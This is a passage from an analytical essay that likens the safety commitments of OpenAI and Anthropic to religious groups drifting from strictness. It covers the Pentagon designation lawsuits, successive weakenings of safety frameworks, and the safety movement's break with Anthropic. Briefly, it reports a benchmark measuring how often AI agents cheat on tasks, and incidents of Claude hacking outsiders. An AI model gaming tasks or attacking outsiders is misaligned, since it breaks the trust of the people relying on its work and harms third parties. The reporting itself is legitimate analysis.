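Anthropic sued. Because Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws, its challenges went to two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped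 military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

On 25 September a panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and they rejected the claim of retaliation. Hegseth and Trump had accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

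On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice the law requires. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

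### What the refusal cost

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work from Claude to other systems. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and harmed its reputation before the listing. Anthropic made this estimate as a litigant, and its revenue grew very quickly throughout the dispute, though it might have grown faster otherwise.

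The whole $200 million contract was worth only about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which published figures imply was about $4.7 billion. The greater danger was that other agencies and contractors would leave too. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon, but not its cloud suppliers. That makes the refusal easier to reconcile with Pfeffer and Salancik, though defying a government that was threatening to scare away other customers still took some courage.

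The refusal was also quite narrow. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (5 March), Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it found a replacement. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Department than differences. A Jehovah's Witness would not have worked for the army at all. Anthropic's position is closer to that of the American Adventists who served as medics but would not carry weapons, and called themselves "conscientious cooperators" instead of objectors. The Adventists held that limit for decades before leaving the matter to individual conscience, so a group that holds a limit once may later give it up.

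The dispute set Anthropic against only part of society. Supporters who filed briefs in the appeals court included former senior military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic moral theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Tension with one part of its environment can bring a group closer to other parts, which is hard to show on a single scale from sect to church.

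### The leaked bill

A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), describes it as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He objected mainly that it would override a great deal of state law, and he thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

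Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made the same complaint more sharply. He said some of the wording seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that the federal rules replacing state law would also make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block them. He acknowledged that the draft had good provisions too, but included it in a list of nine reasons to doubt what Anthropic had become. The list also cited the company's enormous deals for computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, changes to its safety policies, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

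In reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, and took responsibility for them. He regarded the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that the "race to the top" works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier, so many of the things Calvin disliked followed from a strategy the company had held for years. He then listed choices that had cost Anthropic money in the past year. The company had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was politically risky for it, and had installed strict safeguards against help with biological weapons. It had also delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and fought with the Pentagon.

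Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly and does not think they were a cover for something else, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The refusal to sell to Chinese-linked companies, for example, cost several hundred million dollars by Amodei's estimate, but it also pleased many people in Washington.

The bill differs from the other cases because nobody is known to have demanded it. Anthropic was trying to shape rules it would have to follow, as Adventists did in the 1880s, when Congress considered a national law to keep Sunday as a day of rest. Adventists generally avoided politics, and they believed that such a law would signal the end of the world, which they eagerly awaited. Yet they lobbied Congress and helped defeat the Sunday bill, arguing that they needed more time to preach that the end was near. A group with institutions and plans has more reason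 to want a predictable government, whatever it expects of the future.

A single set of national rules would be convenient for any large AI company, which is a reason to examine the draft's treatment of state law closely. It does not prove that Anthropic wrote that part for convenience, since a company that sincerely wanted strong regulation might also prefer one federal law to fifty different state laws. The critics base their case on the draft both overriding state powers and setting a high bar for federal ones. Amodei reportedly answered that the company could have handled the matter better, but this does not explain why the draft did both.

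### Has dependence predicted concession?

OpenAI has mostly yielded to the outside parties it depends on. It changed its structure when it needed money, and removed the caps on investors' returns when investors made their funding conditional on a new structure. It kept nonprofit control when public officials with power over the deal insisted on it. The evidence on Anthropic is more mixed. It sought Gulf money despite its reluctance because it needed capital, but it kept its position on surveillance and weapons when the US government threatened it.

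These cases are a biased sample, because a refusal that ends in court leaves thousands of pages of records, while a company that quietly drops an idea because a major investor would dislike it may leave none. Investors, customers and governments may have much of their influence this way, before anyone makes a demand. Anthropic could also replace the money it got from the Pentagon. It would face a harder test if a cloud company or a falling share price pushed it to release a model that its own researchers wanted to hold back. Delaying Mythos counts in Anthropic's favour here, but the company did so before it had public shareholders, and the first $70 billion of its commitments falls due over the coming year.

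## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety commitments have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made and revised many safety commitments. When a lab revises a published commitment, readers can compare the two dated versions, whereas a quiet concession to an investor leaves little evidence. If the labs are drifting, their commitments should come to resemble those of their rivals.

### OpenAI's Charter and mission

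OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, less than three years after its founding. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer AGI project, and said this might apply when, for example, the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also made leading in AI official policy, writing that it had to stay at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

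OpenAI has never acted on its promise to help a safer rival. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, yet the two companies compete for the same customers. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to AGI, so it can leave the promise in place indefinitely without having to act on it. The promise still formally sets OpenAI apart from other labs, but it has not visibly changed how the company competes.

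OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission several times in its tax filings. In the filing for 2016, it said its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it wanted to share its plans openly. By the filing for 2018, it had dropped the sentence about openness. In the filing for 2022, it described AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the filing for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without "safely" or the phrase about financial return.

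The loss of "safely" is weak evidence for critics' view that OpenAI cared less about safety, because OpenAI had used almost the same short sentence in its Charter since 2018. In both OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the next sentence commits the company to developing AI safely. The loss of the phrase about financial return matters more, because OpenAI had removed the caps on its investors' returns by the time it submitted that filing. In that respect it had become much more like its rivals.

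### What OpenAI allows itself to release

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI replaced it with a second version in April 2025.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Nothing above "medium" risk | "High" risk allowed with sufficient safeguards |
| A rival releases a dangerous model | No exception | OpenAI may relax its own requirements |
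| Persuasion | One of four areas tested | No longer tested under the framework |
| Models that replicate themselves or hide their abilities | Partly covered, under autonomy | Separate categories for research |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance on how to test for and guard against them. The change to the release rule is smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if the safeguards brought its risk down to medium.

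The exception for rivals is a bigger change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI's standard now depends partly on what its least careful serious competitor releases.

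OpenAI also stopped testing how well its models can persuade people. It said it would manage that risk through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning, and by monitoring how people use its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion. That was the highest level the old rules allowed for release, so OpenAI dropped the category when it was close to restricting releases.

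Outside readers gave the second version mixed reviews. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the first version had barely mentioned. But the post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only dangers OpenAI can name and measure in advance.

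A regulator has since pushed OpenAI to restore part of what it dropped. In May 2026 the company published the governance framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still being the foundation. The new document has a section on harmful manipulation, a risk that overlaps with persuasion and that developers should assess under the EU's code of practice.

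OpenAI's 2025 revision narrowed the difference between its safety commitments and Anthropic's. Anthropic, which many people considered stricter, had broadened its own exception for when rivals are careless six months earlier.

### OpenAI's safety teams and the October dismissals

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, drawn up that December, listed Superalignment among the teams that would contribute.

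OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI responded that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, where that work would have more influence. It later dissolved two smaller groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, and called the second closure a routine reorganisation.

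OpenAI's promise of computing power is a better test of its commitment to safety than the team's dissolution, because the promise was specific. Safety work can continue after a team is gone, and the rest of a company can easily ignore a specialist team. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never came close to supplying the promised amount. If so, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise before it dissolved the team.

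On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

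The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

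Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more eagerly against people it finds troublesome. The dismissals changed no published commitment. Their effect on drift depends on whether the remaining researchers now tell outside evaluators less. The three researchers fear this, but so far there is no other evidence of it.

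### Anthropic and the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public only once other companies' models were closer to it in capability.

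A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Some people in the safety movement said that Anthropic's leaders had privately given the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic had never published such a promise, so the dispute is about what its leaders said in private. Still, the company's policy clearly changed between 2022, when it held back a model, and 2024, when it competed for first place.

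Anthropic now defends its wish to lead by arguing that its "race to the top" works better when it is ahead. As evidence for the strategy, Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a few recruits tell the companies they turned down about a responsible practice at Anthropic, those companies almost always take more interest in it. He gives no figures, and he has an obvious stake in the strategy working. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which Anthropic had hoped in 2023 to avoid.

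Anthropic has sometimes made this point more bluntly. Mowshowitz lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, including one about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better. Anthropic's position on whether to lead has moved much closer to that of its rivals, which all want to be first too.

### Nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy

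Anthropic's main safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. It modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models would need to meet higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-2 for its existing models and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

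According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the most notable part of the policy was a commitment to pause. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, the company would stop training more powerful ones, delay releasing new ones, or both. No other developer had published such a policy.

Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The table draws mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

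| Version | Loosened or removed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three. The ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; formal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
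| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause; security against hostile states as a commitment of its own | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; a promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
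| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (direction unclear) | Revised rules on when to report on a single model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff are sure to see full Risk Reports | Duty to disclose when it has redacted a report |

This table can't show how much each change matters. Removing the promise to pause matters more than most of the other changes, and some of the looser rules may be better than the ones they replaced.

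When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse (Anthropic, 2026). A reader could see this as learning from experience or as moving a deadline after missing it. Because the delay was only three days, the first reading seems fairer.

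The change of May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and about a week later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the company for weakening the standard just before having to meet it. Anthropic said that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. That may be true, but the company could have made the same argument a year earlier, when it had less to gain from it.

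### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version turned the policy's strongest safety measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

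Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore already weaker than the one it made in 2023. Many people had still understood it as binding,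 and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements could in theory produce the same safeguards, but Anthropic used to need evidence about its rivals to justify doing less, and now it doesn't have to do more without such evidence.

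Williams and Freund were unhappy with the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it more honest to drop the promise than to keep it and use the exception. The old rules had also given the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. But they worry that losing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

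Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
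- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic's founders worried about this kind of race, and it seems the most likely kind. Amodei has written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

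### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use when it dropped the promise. It still commits to at least ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also still has a senior officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous way for staff to report violations, and a commitment not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are separate from this policy, and it kept them when the Pentagon demanded their removal.

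The Risk Reports are probably the most important addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must explain how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund found no other leading company that did this in a structured way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes some modest claims, including that the company's defences are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing.

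Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap ambitious but not binding, and it has met at least some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Meeting self-chosen goals is weaker evidence of commitment than keeping a promise that hurts the company, but publishing the goals lets outsiders see when Anthropic misses or lowers one.

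Anthropic now stands out from its rivals less for what it promises to do and more for what it promises to disclose. Its promises to act became less distinctive partly because others followed its lead. By early 2026, eleven more companies had adopted similar safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks. In the same period, Anthropic's own rules became more conditional, which made them more like OpenAI's.

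Both labs have also responded to the new laws by writing a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy, and Anthropic did so first. Calvin called Anthropic's document a weaker alternative to its main policy because it has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility.

### A threshold crossed

The new policy was soon tested. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees, or expects to see, AI double the pace of progress. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two, with the speed-up plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to grow.

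The policy gives an example in which better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a measure of progress by 9 each year. If the pace is *a* times the normal one, the yearly gain is

9^*a*

In the example, doubling the pace would raise the yearly gain from 9 to 9² = 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw confidential data, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private August report. That would make the yearly gain in the example about 76, so by METR's calculation Anthropic was very close to its threshold.

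METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator, in a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement of this finding, the company's most important on safety that year, on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

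The announcement fits two readings of the February rewrite. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier, lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold. A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic removed it just before having to declare it crossed. Anthropic's defenders could reply that the company declared the higher threshold met once doing so no longer risked forcing a pause, so the old rules had discouraged candour.

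Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop or invoke its exception for cases where rivals were careless. Under version 3.4, it must pursue ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, test its models' alignment, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review.

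### The November delay

Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved.

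This is close to what the old promise might have required, since Anthropic held back a more powerful model while it improved its safeguards. The main difference is that the old policy would have required the company to meet a security standard before continuing, whereas now it will continue when its leaders are satisfied, which could be as early as January. A six-week delay is also a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause people imagined in 2023.

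Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors therefore don't always punish a company for caution, although one morning's trading can't show how they would react to a year-long delay.

Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Until then, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggests for everyone. This applies the policy's collective action argument to a specific rule, since Anthropic is willing to act first but not to restrict itself much more than its competitors do.

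Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. It committed in the autumn to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and has started working with them. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it uses its computing power. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, readers couldn't check why METR had found the risk low.

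### How outsiders rate the two labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. Anthropic received a C in December 2024 and a C+ in both July and December 2025. OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C and then to a C+ in the same three rounds of grading. Anthropic still had the highest score in December 2025, although its letter grade was the same as OpenAI's. Neither company received better than a D on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

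These grades suggest that OpenAI moved towards Anthropic more than Anthropic moved towards OpenAI. The experts and criteria changed somewhat between editions, so small differences mean little. The December 2025 grades don't reflect Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which came later.

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

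| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Claude cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's model, which fits poorly with Anthropic's reputation for safety. Both cheated far less than the worst models, and the two Google models differed so much that a developer's general attitude can't explain the results. Ordinary customers also benefit from models that rarely cheat, so a company with no particular creed would want them too. The tracker measures how models behave in certain tests, while the institute's grades mostly concern how companies behave, so a lab could do well on one and badly on the other.

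### The break with the safety movement

As OpenAI's and Anthropic's written commitments became more alike, parts of the safety movement turned against Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. In November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Coxon then spoke at the protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

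Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company remained committed to a race to the top on safety. Amodei gives a fuller reply in his essay of 30 November. He agrees with the protesters that there should be limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

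The two sides disagree mainly about how Anthropic's presence at the frontier affects other AI companies. Amodei thinks it makes rivals more careful. Some critics think it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

The break also doesn't prove that Anthropic changed more than its critics did. When the company began, AI that does most of the work of building its successor was a distant prospect. Anthropic now says it has crossed a threshold meant to detect the arrival of such AI. Someone who supported a careful lab in 2021 might oppose the same lab today on the same principles. The movement is also divided over Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company harshly, credits it with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is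 still inadequate.

None of these disputes is known to have produced a new lab, although church-sect theory would predict a new, stricter breakaway at about this point. Coxon has campaigned in public. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its priorities, might otherwise have started a lab, but he joined Anthropic, an existing rival that seemed strict.

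The cost of computing power would discourage anyone from founding a lab, but the critics' beliefs may be a greater obstacle. Methodists who thought their church had grown lax could found a stricter one, but a researcher who believes nobody should be building more powerful AI has little reason to start a company that builds it.

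## What slows or reverses the drift

Unless someone founds a stricter rival, the founders' standards will survive only if the existing labs keep them. Some religious groups have slowed their drift, and a few have reversed it for a time. Both their methods and the ways those methods failed have rough counterparts in AI labs.

### Recruiting from a stricter population

By the 1990s, American Adventists had been growing more comfortable with their society for about a century. In *When Immigrants Take Over*, Lawson asked whether immigrants from poorer countries might reverse this. He studied the New York area, which had about 4,500 Adventists in 1944, nearly all white or African American. By 1996 it had an estimated 34,480 active members, of whom almost nine in ten were immigrants or belonged to immigrant families and only 947 were white.

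The newcomers were stricter in many ways. Their churches banned cinema-going, Christmas trees and wedding rings. Haitian pastors refused to marry couples if the woman was pregnant, though these couples could often find an English-speaking Adventist church that would marry them. In the first three months of 1996, Hispanic congregations in one of the area's two church districts baptised 149 people and expelled 110, while the rest of that district baptised 114 and expelled nine.

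The expulsions are better evidence than a survey Lawson also cites, in which 95 percent of Hispanic Adventists went to church at least weekly, compared with less than half of American Adventists. The researchers handed out that survey at church services, where they were bound to find regular churchgoers. The immigrants were not stricter about everything. They were quite comfortable with government, since Adventists in the Caribbean had served as cabinet ministers and the church had got on well with several Latin American military regimes.

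Lawson concluded that immigration had slowed the drift only temporarily and only where immigrants were concentrated. Many immigrants were upwardly mobile, and their children were assimilating much faster than their parents. He measured change by whether congregations had appointed women elders, which most of the immigrants' home churches opposed. More than a third of West Indian congregations had done so, compared with 2 of 38 Hispanic congregations, 2 of 25 Haitian ones and none of the 5 Korean ones. West Indians spoke English and had mixed most with American Adventists. The two Hispanic congregations with women elders were mainly Puerto Rican, and Puerto Ricans had generally been in New York longer than other Hispanic members.

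These groups may have differed before they arrived, and Lawson did not follow the same congregations over time. The difference between generations is more convincing. Among Hispanic Adventists, 37 percent of young people supported ordaining women, compared with 21 percent of adults. Many other young people had left the church.

Whether the effect is temporary depends on how long strict people keep arriving. Suppose that each year a share *f* of the members are new, and that newcomers are stricter than the surrounding society by an amount *g*. Everyone else loses a share *d* of their remaining extra strictness each year. The average member's extra strictness then settles at

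f × g / (1 − (1 − f)(1 − d))

If *f* and *d* are both a tenth, this comes to about 53 percent of *g*, so the group stays about half as strict as its newcomers for as long as they keep coming. If newcomers stop coming, the group's strictness halves in about seven years.

For a lab, the stricter population is the AI safety community, which is small. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. To hire the equivalent of a tenth of its present staff from this community each year, Anthropic would need about 500 recruits. The community has grown since 2022, but other employers want the same people, and some of its members now consider Anthropic part of the problem.

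Recruits can also change after they arrive. Lawson expected that the immigrants who rose to lead the church would be the more assimilated ones, and that they would learn the habits of the existing leaders. A lab that promotes whoever works most smoothly with its current managers could hire many people worried about safety and still have few of them in charge.

### Leaders who raise the tension again

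The sociologist Armand Mauss described a deliberate reversal in his 1994 book *The Angel and the Beehive*. After Latter-day Saints officially gave up polygamy in 1890, they spent several decades becoming respectable. When Mauss surveyed them in Salt Lake City and San Francisco in the 1960s, he found them close to other Americans on many social questions. Their leaders then began what he called retrenchment. They brought the church's programmes under central control and stressed obedience to its living prophet. They also expanded missionary work, sent more teenagers to religious classes and urged families to set aside one evening a week for religion at home.

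Mauss thought a religious movement needs some tension with society to keep its identity, but will provoke repression if it has too much. Leaders who notice that their group has gone too far in either direction can steer it back. On this view, a group may swing between strictness and accommodation for as long as it lasts, whereas Niebuhr expected accommodation to be permanent.

Leaders caused only part of the change. American society became more permissive in the same years, so a church that just kept its rules on sex and drink would also have been more at odds with its neighbours. The leaders also revived obedience and family discipline but not polygamy or the early Saints' experiments with common property, and they stayed on good terms with the government. A group can therefore become stricter without returning to what its founders wanted. Later leaders can also change course, and in a 2011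 article Mauss argued that the church had gone back to seeking respectability.

OpenAI's leaders may be attempting something similar. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree to limit how intelligent their systems become and to require safeguards before each further step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal revives the worry that led them to found the company. But an agreement covering every lab would not make OpenAI more different from its rivals, and it would not bind OpenAI until the others accepted it. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of leaders raising tension, because Anthropic acted alone and immediately. Neither company has yet done anything comparable to the retrenchment among Latter-day Saints, which changed how ordinary members spent their week for decades.

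### Reform from below

Roger Finke and Rodney Stark thought that churches could also become stricter from the bottom up, and *The New Holy Clubs* tests this idea on recent data from Methodist congregations. Finke and Stark expected "market-dependent" groups to return to higher tension under certain conditions. A church that lives on taxes or an old endowment can ignore empty pews, but one that depends on its members' gifts has to offer something that people will give up time and money for.

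They also expected reform to begin with the clergy. When a denomination shrinks, its pulpits offer less status and comfort, so a larger share of the people who still want them are devout. In one regional conference, they found that congregations whose ministers belonged to an evangelical renewal group did better than the others at increasing attendance and income. This supports the idea that a lax denomination can contain growing strict congregations. It doesn't show that the ministers caused the growth, since evangelical ministers may have gone to places where people already wanted them. It also doesn't show that the denomination as a whole was changing direction.

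The later history of the United Methodist Church suggests how such reform can fail. In 2019 conservative reformers, with strong support from delegates overseas, won a vote to tighten the church's bans on same-sex weddings and gay clergy. By the end of 2023, about a quarter of its American congregations had left anyway, most of them conservative, and many had joined a stricter new denomination. Their departure made it easier for the remaining members to lift the bans in 2024.

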